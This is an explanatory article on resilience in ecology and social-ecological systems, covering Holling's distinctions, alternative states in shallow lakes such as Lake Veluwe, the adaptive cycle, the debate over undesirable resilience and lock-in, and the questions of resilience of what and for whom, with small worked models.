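# Undesirable resilience and rigidity traps: when a system is too good at staying the same

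## What resilience means in the study of people and nature

In ecology and the fields that have borrowed from it, resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. The term usually applies to social-ecological systems, in which people, their institutions and the natural systems they depend on are studied as one. Examples include a fishery and a farming district together with its soils and rivers. Unlike in everyday speech, calling a system resilient here implies no approval, and a polluted lake can be as resilient as a clean one.

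### Engineering resilience and ecological resilience

Discussions of resilience usually start with *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a review by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling (1973). Ecologists had adopted from physics the practice of finding a system's equilibrium and studying how the system behaves near it. Holling thought this approach suited a machine with one task in a predictable setting, but rather poorly suited animal populations, which weather and people constantly disturb. For such populations, it is more useful to ask whether they persist at all.

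Holling made his argument using models of predators and prey. On a graph of predator numbers against prey numbers, a point shows the size of both populations and traces a path as they change. In the simplest models, either all paths spiral in to one resting point or all spiral outwards until a species dies out. Under more realistic assumptions, such as a minimum density below which the prey cannot breed, only paths that start inside a bounded region settle down, and the rest end in extinction. Holling called this region a domain of attraction. Later writers mostly call it a basin of attraction and its edge a threshold.

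In 1973, Holling separated two properties that ecologists had treated as one. He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, quickly and with little fluctuation, and resilience as the ability to absorb change and still persist. A system can be highly resilient but not very stable, like the fir and spruce forests of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that lives there, is very rare for decades and then erupts when a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir. The outbreak kills most of the mature fir, which would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch, and then the budworm population collapses too. Six such outbreaks have occurred since the early 1700s. In Holling's account, the forest community persists because of these large swings in numbers.

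Holling's paper offers more examples than firm results. In *Resilience Redounding*, an introduction to a reprint, Savage describes it as a call to arms and says Holling draws few true conclusions from it. Holling defined the terms more firmly later, in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of its return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can take before different processes come to control it.

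The distinction between stability and resilience matters because a system can gain one while losing the other. Holling bases this argument partly on African grasslands, which wild herds grazed in intense bursts with pauses between. The bursts favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers instead kept a steady, moderate number of cattle, which gave the productive grasses a permanent advantage. Output rose and became steadier, so by that measure the ranch was improving even as the drought-resistant grasses dwindled. A drought that the old grassland would have survived could now let woody shrubs take over the ranch.

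### The clear lake and the turbid lake

A shallow lake is the standard example of a system with more than one basin. It may have clear water and a bed of submerged plants, or it may be turbid, murky with algae and mud, and have few plants. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how each condition maintains itself. In clear water, plants hold down the sediment and take up nutrients that algae would use. They also shelter water fleas, tiny animals that eat algae, from fish. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and foraging fish stir up the mud, fish eat the water fleas, and the algae bloom.

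Ecologists picture this as a stability landscape. The lake's condition is a ball on a surface with two valleys, called basins of attraction, one clear and one turbid, with a ridge between them. A storm or a die-off of plants pushes the ball, which rolls back if it has not crossed the ridge. The surface also changes as fertiliser and sewage add nutrients. The clear valley shrinks, although the ball may lie almost where it always did. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) stress that an observer would notice little, because the water stays clear while the lake loses resilience, and that people then blame the storm that finally tips it.

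A small model in the same paper shows the mechanics. Let *x* be the nutrients suspended in algae, which make the water murky. Then

*dx/dt = a − bx + r·xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)*

where *a* is the inflow of nutrients, *b* the rate at which the lake loses them and *r* the rate at which it recycles them internally. Recycling switches on around the level *h*, and a larger *p* makes the switch steeper. Two stable states can exist only if, at its steepest, recycling rises faster with *x* than removal does.

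If *b*, *r* and *h* are 1 and *p* is 8 (arbitrary values), a lake with an inflow of 0.5 can settle at a murkiness of about 0.50 or about 1.45, and the threshold between them is 1. Raising the inflow to 0.6 moves the clear state only to 0.62, but it lowers the threshold to about 0.90, so the push needed to tip the lake shrinks from 0.50 to 0.28. Above an inflow of about 0.66, the clear state no longer exists, and the lake turns turbid without any push. Cutting the inflow back to 0.6 or 0.5 then leaves it turbid, because the turbid state disappears only when the inflow drops below about 0.39.

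This gap between the nutrient level at which the lake turns turbid and the lower level at which it clears is called hysteresis. It explains why removing the original cause may fail to restore the original condition. Nutrients made the lake turbid, but the mud, the fish and the loss of plants now keep it that way. One remedy is to cut nutrients well below the level at which the lake turned turbid. Another is to weaken the feedbacks directly, for instance by removing fish.

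In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) followed Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands for about three decades. The lake, which averages 1.5 metres deep, lost its meadows of underwater plants in the late 1960s, when total phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the phosphorus load fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Algae soon declined, with their pigment, chlorophyll-a, dropping from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50. But the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a fish that feeds in the mud, kept stirring up sediment. Plants returned to the shallows first. Commercial fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare, and by 1996 the whole lake was clear, with phosphorus below 0.10 milligrams per litre, less than half the level at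 which the plants had vanished. The clear state also had some resilience. Dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake in 2002, but it cleared again from 2003, once the dredging had finished. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot formally demonstrate cause and effect.

Researchers dispute how far other lakes follow this pattern. Scheffer and colleagues themselves warned that neither a sudden change nor a self-reinforcing feedback proves that a system has two stable states, because a system with only one can also respond steeply. They looked for a combination of repeated shifts, known feedbacks and a model that fits. Few cases pass such tests. Capon et al. (2015) reviewed 135 freshwater papers, selected in a way that favoured finding abrupt change, and found little evidence of alternative stable states outside some shallow temperate lakes. Such shifts do not look common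 in satellite data or long records either. Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022), in *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale*, found that few of 1,015 lakes had undergone one, though the number is growing. *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* reports the potential for such a shift in only 13 per cent of 24,452 lake records.

The most direct challenge comes from *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023), which examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If lakes have two alternative states, averaging each lake's data over more years should reveal two distinct groups, and a single line relating algae to nutrients should fit no better. If there is only one state, the line should fit better as more years are averaged. The test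 distinguished these cases in simulated data. In the real lakes, phosphorus explained 70 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages, and no second group appeared. Davidson and colleagues attribute slow recoveries to long-lived fish, buried seeds and old phosphorus leaking from the mud, which may make a lake lag ten or fifteen years behind changes in its nutrient supply. They add that where managers removed fish without cutting nutrients, the water usually turned murky again within five to ten years.

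The difference matters in practice because managers can wait for a lagging lake to recover but have to intervene in a trapped one. However, the five-year test covers only 99 lakes and measures only algae. In Lake Veluwe, algae declined with phosphorus, much as Davidson and colleagues would expect, but stirred-up mud kept the water cloudy, which a chlorophyll test would have missed. On the other hand, the lake took seventeen years to clear after 1979, which is close to what a simple lag would produce. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a recent review, still treats shallow lakes as the model case of a tipping system. The safer reading is that the feedbacks are real, but that researchers have to show for each lake whether they are strong enough to create two basins.

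### Four aspects of resilience

Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, distinguish four aspects of resilience, including latitude, resistance and precariousness. Latitude is the width of the basin, or how much a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. Resistance is the depth of the basin, or how hard it is to shift the system. Precariousness is how close the system is to the threshold. In the model lake with an inflow of 0.5, the clear basin extends up to a murkiness of 1. Suppose one lake rests at 0.5 and a wet spring has pushed another to 0.9. Both are in the same basin and have the same latitude, but the second is far more precarious because it is much closer to the threshold.

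These aspects do not always change together. Human body temperature is precarious because it is very close to a lethal limit, but it seldom crosses that limit because evolution has produced strong regulation. Walker and colleagues point out that managed fisheries and farmland have not had comparable time to develop safeguards, so we can't assume that a system operating close to its limit has them.

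Panarchy, the fourth aspect of resilience, is the influence of what happens at larger and smaller scales. Over decades, farmers around a lake apply more fertiliser and manure than their crops take up. Phosphorus builds up in the soil, and the lake's clear basin narrows while its turbid one widens. Someone who studied only the lake would see the basins change shape but would not find the cause.

Walker and colleagues call all this a metaphor, and they recommend judging the aspects together qualitatively rather than trying to quantify each one separately. Researchers can draw and measure the surface for only a few social-ecological systems.

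### Adapting and transforming

People are part of these systems, and adaptability is their capacity to influence resilience, intentionally or not. Managers of a turbid lake might chemically bind its phosphate, which moves the ball towards the clear valley without changing the landscape. Or farmers might change how they use the land so that soil phosphorus declines and the turbid valley shrinks. Walker and colleagues count both as adaptability. In either case, the same few quantities, such as nutrients, plants and algae, still describe the lake.

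Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when ecological, economic or social conditions have made the existing one untenable. Whereas adaptability means moving within the landscape or reshaping it, transformability means leaving it, because the landscape's axes are the variables that define the existing system. For a cattle ranch, these might be grass, shrubs and livestock, and every point on the landscape, good or bad, is some combination of the three. Moving to another point cannot replace cattle ranching with something else, because the landscape has no axis for anything else.

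Ranchers in south-eastern Zimbabwe made such a change. After decades of cattle ranching, the rangeland had deteriorated and the terms of trade had worsened. A severe drought in the early 1980s then prompted many of them to remove their livestock and fences and combine their land into a few wildlife conservancies, which they ran collectively for tourism and hunting. Wildlife and visitors now defined the system, and the amount of grass per cow was no longer relevant. Walker and colleagues list Zimbabwe among places where an autocratic regime at a higher level pulled a transformed region back. They also admit that the line between a changed system and a new one is fuzzy, and in practice where it falls depends a good deal on which variables the observer chose at the start.

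### The adaptive cycle

Holling's adaptive cycle describes how a system's resilience changes as it ages. It has four phases, and the budworm forest fits them well. In the growth phase, young trees spread into open ground where resources are plentiful. In the conservation phase, the stand matures, growth slows, and the trees hold a growing share of the available light and nutrients. In the release phase, dry years and budworm cause the mature stand to collapse within a few seasons. In the reorganisation phase, seedlings compete for the freed resources, and the next forest may resemble the last one or differ from it.

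In their 2002 book *Panarchy*, Holling and the American ecologist Lance Gunderson track the cycle with three variables: potential, connectedness and resilience. Potential is accumulated wealth in a broad sense, such as timber and nutrients in a forest or money and skills in a society. Connectedness is how tightly the parts control one another.

| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
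| Growth | Low, rising | Low, rising | High |
| Conservation | High | High | Low |
| Release | Falls sharply | High, then breaks down | Low, then rising |
| Reorganisation | High, in loose form | Low | High |

*A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) describes how a system moving from growth to conservation has to spend more and more of its resources on maintaining its own structure, and becomes less flexible and more vulnerable to outside shocks. In the ordinary cycle, resilience therefore falls as potential and connectedness rise. For example, a young, mixed stand of trees survives dry years that ruin a dense, mature one. The rigidity trap is an exception, because potential, connectedness and resilience are all high at once.

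The mature stand has low resilience, even though Holling took the same forest as a model of high resilience, because the two descriptions apply at different scales. Each stand collapses in turn, but the forest as a whole persists. Two kinds of link connect such cycles. In a "revolt", a collapse at a small, fast scale spreads to a larger, slower one, as when pests or fire run through a landscape whose patches are all the same age. In "remember", a larger, slower level supplies the material from which a smaller one rebuilds, such as a seed bank in a forest or long-standing institutions in a society.

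Not all systems follow the adaptive cycle. A bog can become a forest through slow accumulation, without collapsing, and some social-ecological systems use resources to stay between the growth and conservation phases for long periods. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues regard a democratic election as a programmed instability because it breaks the hold of those in power and lets in new players without the losses of a real collapse. They based their claims on a comparison of 15 regional case studies, and called them propositions because nobody had tested them rigorously.

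They were most doubtful about the social half of the theory. There were many published examples of thresholds and alternative regimes in ecosystems but few in societies, and they left open whether social systems have attractors like those in ecosystems. Unlike the organisms in a lake, people can foresee a threshold and avoid it, or cross it on purpose. Anyone who applies the lake example to a ministry or an industry has to identify the feedbacks that hold that institution in place, because the feedbacks in the lake are not evidence for them.

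## When a harmful state is the resilient one

Many scientific and policy organisations want to overhaul the global food system because it harms people and the environment. Other policy and business initiatives want the same system to withstand economic and environmental shocks better, for instance by shoring up existing supply chains, which also makes those chains harder for reformers to replace. Oliver, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming undesirable resilience in the global food system*, warn that these aims can conflict, because short-term security for a few vested interests may undermine what benefits society in the long run.

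### A definition with two parts

Oliver and colleagues call this problem undesirable resilience. Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems*, give their definition as "resilience of aspects of a system that reinforce undesirable outcomes for society". As the word "aspects" implies, the harmful part need not be the whole system. Multinational investors, for example, acquire land in several countries so that a drought, financial crash or war in one of them does not interrupt supply. But this can also entrench food insecurity and loss of influence among small farmers and local communities. A critic may well want to change the pattern of land ownership without interrupting the food supply.

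The definition combines a descriptive claim, that certain features persist through disturbance, with a value judgement, that their outcomes are bad. Evidence can settle only the descriptive claim, and who is entitled to make the value judgement is a separate question.

Harm and resilience are separate properties of a state, and either can occur without the other. A lake that stays murky while a town pours sewage into it is in a bad state, but it isn't necessarily resilient, since the sewage may be all that keeps it murky. The test is whether the lake stays murky after the sewage stops. The harm a state does also doesn't show how hard it is to change. *Resilience reconciled* (Allen, Angeler and colleagues, 2019) notes that an oppressive dictatorship can be highly resilient, while toxic algal blooms may respond more readily to management.

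Dornelles and colleagues also describe undesirable resilience as dynamics that reinforce vulnerabilities or hinder a transformation towards sustainable development. This wording largely settles in advance that sustainability is the standard of judgement. *The Normativity of Resilience*, by Cañizares, gives the example of Cuba, which combined a high level of human development with an acceptable ecological footprint while denying its citizens equal access to political office. The persistence of such a regime might not count as undesirable when judged by sustainability, but it easily could under the broader definition. The broader definition is more useful because it can include such cases, although it leaves more room for disagreement.

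### The same equation for good and bad states

A toy model shows how little the descriptive half depends on the judgement. Imagine a tax office where officials tend to behave as their colleagues do. In a mostly honest office, colleagues report a clerk who takes bribes, and in a mostly corrupt one they squeeze out a clerk who refuses them. Let *x* measure the honesty of the office, from around −1 (corrupt) to around +1 (honest), and let it change over time according to

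*dx/dt = k(x − x³) + c*

where *k* is the strength of the pull that colleagues exert on one another and *c* is steady pressure from outside, such as inspections. When *c* is 0, the office can rest at −1, 0 or +1, because *x − x³* is zero at each of them. Only −1 and +1 last. The slightest nudge sends an office at 0 towards one side or the other, so 0 is the threshold between the two basins. A little outside pressure moves the lasting states slightly, but they stay near −1 and +1.

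When an honest office lapses slightly, its state is *x = 1 + u*, where *u* is small. Then *x − x³* is close to −2*u*, so the lapse fades at a rate of 2*k*. The same calculation at −1 gives the same rate, so a corrupt office returns to corruption after a small move toward honesty as quickly as an honest office recovers from a small lapse.

Inspectors who want to reform the corrupt office must overcome the pull back towards −1. That pull is strongest at *x* = −1/√3 (about −0.58), where it equals 2*k*/(3√3) (about 0.385*k*). If *c* stays above this value, the office crosses to the honest side. If *c* is lower, the office shifts a little and stops. By symmetry, a criminal gang needs to push just as hard in the other direction to ruin the honest office.

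Doubling *k* from 1 to 2 raises the recovery rate from 2 to 4 and increases the sustained push needed for escape from about 0.385 to about 0.770. A steady push of 0.5 would reform the corrupt office when *k* is 1. When *k* is 2, the same push moves the office only from −1 to about −0.84, and the office slides back once the inspectors leave. The distance from either state to the threshold is still 1, so in the terms of Walker and colleagues, the basins have become deeper but no wider. A sudden change of more than 1, such as the replacement of most of the staff, therefore tips the office whatever the value of *k*.

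All of this holds for both states. If someone relabels the scale so that +1 means corrupt and −1 means honest, and reverses the sign of *c* to match, the equation does not change, so nothing in it marks either state as good. Real institutions are rarely so symmetrical, and reformers can use the asymmetry. Legal protection for clerks who report bribes, for instance, might strengthen the pull towards honesty without strengthening the pull towards corruption. But a measure that only binds colleagues more tightly together will protect whichever state the office is already in.

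The model also shows why it helps to distinguish between measures of resilience. According to a summary by TABLE, a website about debates on food systems, Oliver and colleagues define resilience as resistance to a disturbance or rapid recovery from it. In the tax office, resistance and recovery speed both rise with *k*, but the distance to the threshold does not.

### Neighbouring terms

Researchers have many other names for harmful persistence. Dornelles and colleagues collected the main terms and their definitions. The most useful distinction among them is whether the definition includes harm.

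Phelan, Henderson-Sellers and Taplin (2013), in *The Political Economy of Addressing the Climate Crisis in the Earth System*, call resilience perverse when it is socially unjust, damages ecosystems or threatens the viability of the system as a whole. Their example is the structural power of fossil fuel interests in the global economy. They think resilience research neglects power, so they combine it with the idea of hegemony, the dominance a group has when others come to accept its interests as their own. Dornelles and colleagues illustrate perverse resilience with the Australian coal industry, citing Evans's 2008 study of the Hunter Valley coalfields. The industry's influence on unions and governments led to ineffective climate policies. This case is perverse, rather than merely undesirable, because one part of a system persists in a way that endangers the rest.

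Unhelpful resilience is a narrower term from ecosystem restoration. It applies when an ecosystem needs help to return to its condition before a disturbance. Lake Veluwe fits if its bream kept the water from clearing, but not if the water was merely slow to clear.

Wicked resilience refers to vicious cycles that interlock at several levels, so that nobody can break one cycle on its own. In a fishing village, for example, poverty might drive overfishing and the shrinking catch deepen the poverty, while traders' loans and national fuel subsidies keep the boats at sea. A local fishing ban would leave the loans and subsidies in place. The researchers who coined the term think it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define objectively, which limits its use in research.

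Maladaptation is an action meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change that ends up increasing it, often for someone else. Allen and colleagues describe an example, without using the term, in which levees protect a riverside community but can worsen flooding downstream. Maladaptation doesn't have to persist, so building the levees would still have been maladaptive even if the community had torn them down after one bad winter.

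The remaining terms describe how things persist and leave open whether that is bad. Path dependence means that earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely. A farmer who has bought specialised machinery has to keep producing at scale to recover the cost, whether the crop is harmful or beneficial. Institutional inertia is the tendency of political institutions to resist change. In South Africa, fragmented government structures kept excluding the people most affected by food insecurity even after the government adopted ambitious goals for including them.

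Lock-in is broader than either. Dornelles and colleagues quote Gregory Unruh's 2000 definition, in which technologies and institutions develop together and increasing returns keep them on the same path. Cañizares, Copeland and Doorn (2021), in *Making Sense of Resilience*, give the example of fossil fuels, which are tied to other industries, technical skills, institutions, habits and values such as freedom of movement. They add that lock-in can be welcome, because a society locked into a sustainable path would be better off than one that merely happened to be on it.

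### Counting the papers

Dornelles and colleagues suspected that this scattered vocabulary keeps researchers from noticing one another's work. At a 2018 workshop in Leipzig, specialists from several disciplines listed ten terms: those above, plus "undesirable resilience", "social trap" and "social-ecological trap". The team then searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers from 1970 to 2018 with these terms or "resilience" in the title, abstract or keywords. They analysed the databases separately, because the two sort papers into fields differently, and relied mainly on Web of Science.

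From 1970 to 1999, 830 papers in nine fields, ranging from history and philosophy to agriculture and ecology, used "resilience", and 490 used any of ten related terms. From 2000 to 2018, the counts were 17,505 and 4,256, so the ratio rose from less than two to one to more than four to one. "Lock-in" was the most common of the ten terms, with 1,697 papers, followed by "path dependency" with 1,069 and "social trap" with about 850.

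The team also measured how evenly each term was used across fields. Because some fields publish far more than others, they first converted each count into papers per million published in that field. They then divided the standard deviation of these rates by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which is zero if every field uses a term equally often and rises as use becomes concentrated in a few.

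| Term | Coefficient of variation across nine fields |
|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.76 |
| Social trap | 0.85 |
| Path dependency | 0.95 |
| Lock-in | 1.03 |

As the team had predicted, all ten terms were less evenly spread than "resilience". They recommended "lock-in" as the shared term. The table shows that it was not the most evenly spread, but it was the most frequent, and it came second for evenness when the team grouped the fields into three broad categories. They also preferred its meaning. In their view, "path dependency" refers mainly to history and "institutional inertia" only to institutions, while "lock-in" covers both the feedbacks that push a system further along its path and those that hold it steady. They intended it to give researchers from different fields a common starting point, not to replace the other terms.

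The recommendation therefore depends more on how often each term appears and on the team's reading of the definitions than on the evenness scores, which are unreliable for rare terms. "Perverse resilience", for example, was the term spread most evenly across the three broad categories, but it appeared in only eight papers. "Social trap" is an awkward synonym because most research on it concerns poverty traps, which are states of low resilience in the adaptive cycle.

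A word search also can't distinguish between a word's different meanings. In all of Web of Science, "lock-in" appeared in 9,379 papers, many of them presumably about the lock-in amplifier, a laboratory instrument. Restricting the search to nine fields removes much of this noise, but not all. "Resilience" is just as ambiguous. Holling's successors use it without a qualifier for polluted lakes as well as clean ones, so some of the 17,505 papers must deal with harmful persistence, and other papers deal with it in terms the workshop did not list. The four-to-one ratio supports the claim that researchers seldom use a special label for harmful resilience. It is much weaker evidence that they neglect the subject, and no evidence of how common harmful resilience is in the world.

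### Is resilience itself a value?

Splitting undesirable resilience into a description and a judgement assumes that "resilience" itself is purely descriptive. Philosophers and resilience researchers disagree about whether it is. In policy documents, the word is often plainly normative, meaning that it carries a judgement about what is good or what people ought to do.

In *Is resilience a normative concept?*, Thorén and Olsson (2017) use a minimal definition in which a system is resilient if it absorbs some disturbance while maintaining some property. They contrast resilience with courage, a term that both describes people and praises them. In their view, courage may have bad consequences but is never bad in itself, whereas the resilience of democracy is good and that of oppression is bad. They conclude that resilience is a descriptive concept.

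Allen and colleagues take a similar position from ecology, saying that calling a system "desired" or "undesired" gives no information about its ability to respond to disturbance. They also think that treating resilience as always desirable hides who gains from it and who is harmed, as with the levees. The geographer Katrina Brown makes the related complaint, in a 2015 book that Dornelles and colleagues quote, that people often use resilience ideas to support business as usual. Her objection is to how people use the concept, so it would hold even if the concept itself were neutral. A neutral-sounding word may even be more useful for defending the status quo than an openly political one.

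Cañizares rejects the argument that resilience cannot be a normative concept because oppression can be resilient. Efficiency can also serve bad ends; an efficient killing machine, for example, is worse than an ordinary one. Yet efficiency is still an instrumental value, meaning that people want it for the sake of something else. A concept can therefore be normative without being good in every case, and resilience might be normative in the same way.

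This shows that Thorén and Olsson's contrast between democracy and oppression cannot settle the matter alone. But the comparison with efficiency is less close than it looks. Cañizares and colleagues describe an efficient process as one that gets more of a *desired* result from the same means, so their definition depends on what someone wants. The ecological definition of resilience does not, since a turbid lake keeps its structure and feedbacks whether or not anybody wants it to. The reply works better in psychology, where some definitions of resilience require a positive course of recovery and calling a person resilient is a compliment. Cañizares's objection that ecologists have no right to impose their meaning on everyone else is fair, but it is a reason for writers to say which meaning they are using.

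Cañizares and colleagues base a second argument on Holling's own writings, where they find resilience presented as part of a programme for reforming environmental management, and as an ability to exploit change as well as absorb it. They conclude that resilience is always normative, and ask why anyone would otherwise care about building it. However, people care about many things that are described in purely descriptive terms, such as rainfall. Holling did recommend resilience to managers, but the budworm forest is resilient in his sense even if someone would prefer a different forest.

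Thorén and Olsson's more important point is that applying the concept involves value judgments. Suppose a flood drives a coastal community from its home and its members settle elsewhere. The community has collapsed if it is essentially a group of people in a certain place, but it may have adapted if it consists of their ties to one another. Similarly, the Sámi of northern Europe have low resilience if being Sámi is mainly about herding reindeer, because outside interests have reduced their access to rangeland. If it is mainly about language, their resilience looks high, since governments have recognised the Sámi languages and more people are speaking them. Once an observer has decided what must persist, whether a society is resilient is a matter of fact, but for most societies, at least, the facts alone do not settle what must persist.

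Whether a harmful system has persisted also depends on how it is defined. When one general overthrows another, a military dictatorship has ended if it is defined by its ruler, but has survived a shock if it is defined by army control. Values can therefore influence a claim of undesirable resilience twice, first in the choice of which features define the system and then in the judgement that its effects are bad. Describing a system as resilient can still be kept separate from judging it harmful, provided that whoever makes the claim names the defining features before looking at the evidence.

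Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax suggested a compromise in a 2007 article, reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*. Ecologists would keep a precise, descriptive concept of resilience, and a looser one would help scientists and policymakers talk to each other. But readers can switch between the two senses without noticing.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk*, the first of its "Resilience Science Must-Knows", mostly treats resilience as something societies need more of. A short passage near the end warns of harmful resilience, with industrial agriculture and fossil fuel economies as examples, and attributes it to powerful groups that protect the status quo. It recommends strengthening systems that promote sustainability and justice, and transforming or dismantling those that do harm.

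The passage makes clear that resilience can be harmful, but its historical example is a poor fit. The centre writes that war, influenza and economic depression a century ago produced both welfare states and fascist regimes, and it expects today's crises, including risks from technologies such as artificial intelligence, to create "conflicting forms of resilience". Welfare states and fascist regimes were new arrangements that replaced old ones, so they illustrate good and bad transformation more than the persistence of something harmful. The centre also offers no method for deciding which existing systems to strengthen and which to dismantle when the same system does both good and harm, as the food supply does.

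## Resilience of what, to what and for whom

A common first step in deciding which systems to strengthen is to ask of each one, "resilience of what, to what, and for whom?" Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) asked "resilience of what to what?" in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, because people who managed land and water kept asking how to measure resilience in a particular place. In *Governance and the Capacity to Manage Resilience in Regional Social-Ecological Systems*, Lebel, Anderies and colleagues (2006) added "for whom?" and also asked who gets to decide. The geographer Raven Cretney put "for whom?" in a title. In *Defining urban resilience*, Meerow, Newell and Stults (2016) also asked when, where and why about resilience in cities.

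### What each blank has to contain

Carpenter and colleagues compared lakes in the Great Lakes region of North America with sheep country in western New South Wales, Australia, where grass competes with shrubs. For both places, they answered "resilience of what?" and "to what?" and proposed ways to measure that resilience.

| | Lake district | Rangeland |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of what | Clear water | A mix of grass and shrubs |
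| Resilience to what | A short-term rise in phosphorus caused by weather or people | A short-term change in climate, grazing or fire |
| Measure in a model | Distance to the threshold, in phosphorus per volume of water | Distance to the threshold, in grass roots per area |
| Stand-in for field use | Phosphorus in the soil, or livestock per area | Extent of woody plants |

The stand-ins are necessary because hardly anyone has enough data to locate a real lake's threshold. Soil phosphorus is fairly easy to measure. A rise in soil phosphorus shrinks the basin of attraction of the clear-water state and enlarges the pulses of phosphorus that rain washes into the lake.

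To test the claim "this lake is resilient", we need to know which features of the lake must persist and at what level they count as lost. We also need to know what kind of disturbance they must withstand, how large it is and how long it lasts. Finally, the claim needs a period, because the same change can make a system more resilient at first and less resilient later. Iron axes, for example, probably helped early farming societies persist for decades, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Over a longer period the axes made such societies less resilient, because once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil.

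Even in one landscape, the answer can reverse when we ask about the resilience of something else. In New South Wales, shrubs spread at the expense of grass, and in the 1990s wool prices fell. Many sheep farmers left, and others switched to goats, which eat some of the shrubs and had become worth more than sheep. Wool production had proved fragile in much of the area, but Carpenter and colleagues thought livestock farming as a whole was likely to be resilient.

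Their table has no row for "for whom", although their text contains the information needed for one. Farmers around a lake largely determine how much phosphorus reaches it, but everyone who uses the lake bears the effects. The Australian graziers mostly bear the consequences of their own grazing. To answer "for whom", a researcher has to name the groups affected and report the outcome for each separately, because an average can stay the same when one group's gains offset another's losses.

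### Moving the boundary

Whether a food supply seems resilient can depend on where a study draws the system's boundary. In the case that Dornelles and colleagues describe, investors' land purchases secure supply at the expense of small farmers, but the same thing can happen without anyone buying land. Suppose a supermarket chain sells 100 tonnes of beans a month, half from each of two districts. Drought halves the harvest in one district, and the chain buys the missing 25 tonnes from the other. Shoppers still get 100 tonnes, but growers in the dry district sell 25 tonnes instead of 50, and they will continue to sell only 25 if the chain keeps its new contracts after the rain returns.

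A researcher who studied only the shops would correctly find that the supply was resilient, and one who studied only the dry district would correctly find a loss that was never recovered. A researcher who studied the whole chain would still miss the district's loss if they only added up the beans, because the total is 100 tonnes throughout.

A narrow boundary can also hide where resilience comes from. Regions often survive a drought because the state sends supplies. Carpenter and colleagues point out that if the state has to support many regions this way, its own resilience may be in doubt.

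Albizua et al. (2019) report that a large irrigation project in Navarre, in northern Spain, made the farmers who adopted it better able to adapt in the short term. It also created institutional conditions for the displacement of small-scale farming. Albizua et al. blame policies designed to favour large farms that produce for the market. The average farm's measured ability to adapt could have risen while this was happening.

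### Specified and general resilience

A claim that names both the system and the disturbance is about specified resilience, such as a city's resilience to floods. General resilience is the capacity to handle disturbances of any kind, including ones nobody has thought of. No single test can establish general resilience, so researchers look for features that ought to help in many situations, such as spare capacity and response diversity. A system has response diversity when several of its parts do the same job but react differently to a shock. On a coral reef, several species of grazing fish keep algae down, so the algae need not take over if overfishing removes one species.

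Measures that improve one kind of resilience, specified or general, can reduce the other. *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (Meerow and Newell, 2016) gives the example of an electricity supply based entirely on wind. It may suit present concerns about energy and climate, but a more varied supply, even one with some fossil fuels, would be easier to adjust later. Two specified aims can also conflict. Blocking access to an important building protects it from attack but slows relief workers after a disaster. Some researchers would therefore put general resilience first. Others want a balance, which seems more sensible for a city that is known to flood.

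### Why a fixed rule cannot smooth everything

Part of this trade-off has a mathematical basis. Nelson, Kintigh and colleagues (2010), in *The Cross-scale Interplay between Social and Biophysical Context*, trace it to work on feedback that the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. They take this work to imply that a system will struggle to be robust to both yearly fluctuations and those that come every fifty years.

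A village with a reservoir can serve as a toy example. Let *d* be the amount by which a year's river flow differs from normal, and *y* the amount by which the water reaching the fields differs from normal. After a year in which the fields went short, the village holds back half of that shortfall to refill the reservoir. After a year of surplus, it releases half of the surplus as extra water. So in year *t*

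*y(t) = d(t) + ½·y(t − 1)*

If the river alternates between one unit above normal and one unit below, the fields settle into swings of only two-thirds of a unit, because the village carries a third of a unit over from each wet year to the next dry one. But if the flow drops by one unit and stays there, the village keeps refilling its reservoir as if the next year will be wet, and the shortfall in the fields grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 units and approaches 2. This rule reduces the swings in the fields when the river's cycle is shorter than about five years and amplifies them when it is longer.

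A different rule would only change which cycles grow. For cycles of frequency *ω*, let *S* be the size of the swings under the rule divided by their size without it. Here *S* is 2/3 when the flow alternates every year (*ω = π*) and 2 when it changes for good (*ω = 0*). Bode worked on amplifiers, but in yearly steps his result becomes

*∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0*, taken from *ω* = 0 to *ω* = *π*

for any stable rule that responds in proportion to past deviations. The logarithm is negative where the rule shrinks the swings and positive where it enlarges them, so every gain at some frequencies has to be balanced by a loss at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

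People sometimes conclude more from the theorem than it supports. It does not determine where the loss falls. A village that released extra water after a dry year would soften a lasting drought but double the yearly swings. The theorem also concerns fast and slow cycles, which are not the same as common and rare events. A once-in-fifty-years flood, for example, is rare but sudden. Finally, the theorem applies only while the rule stays the same, and villagers who realise that the drought is lasting can stop refilling the reservoir.

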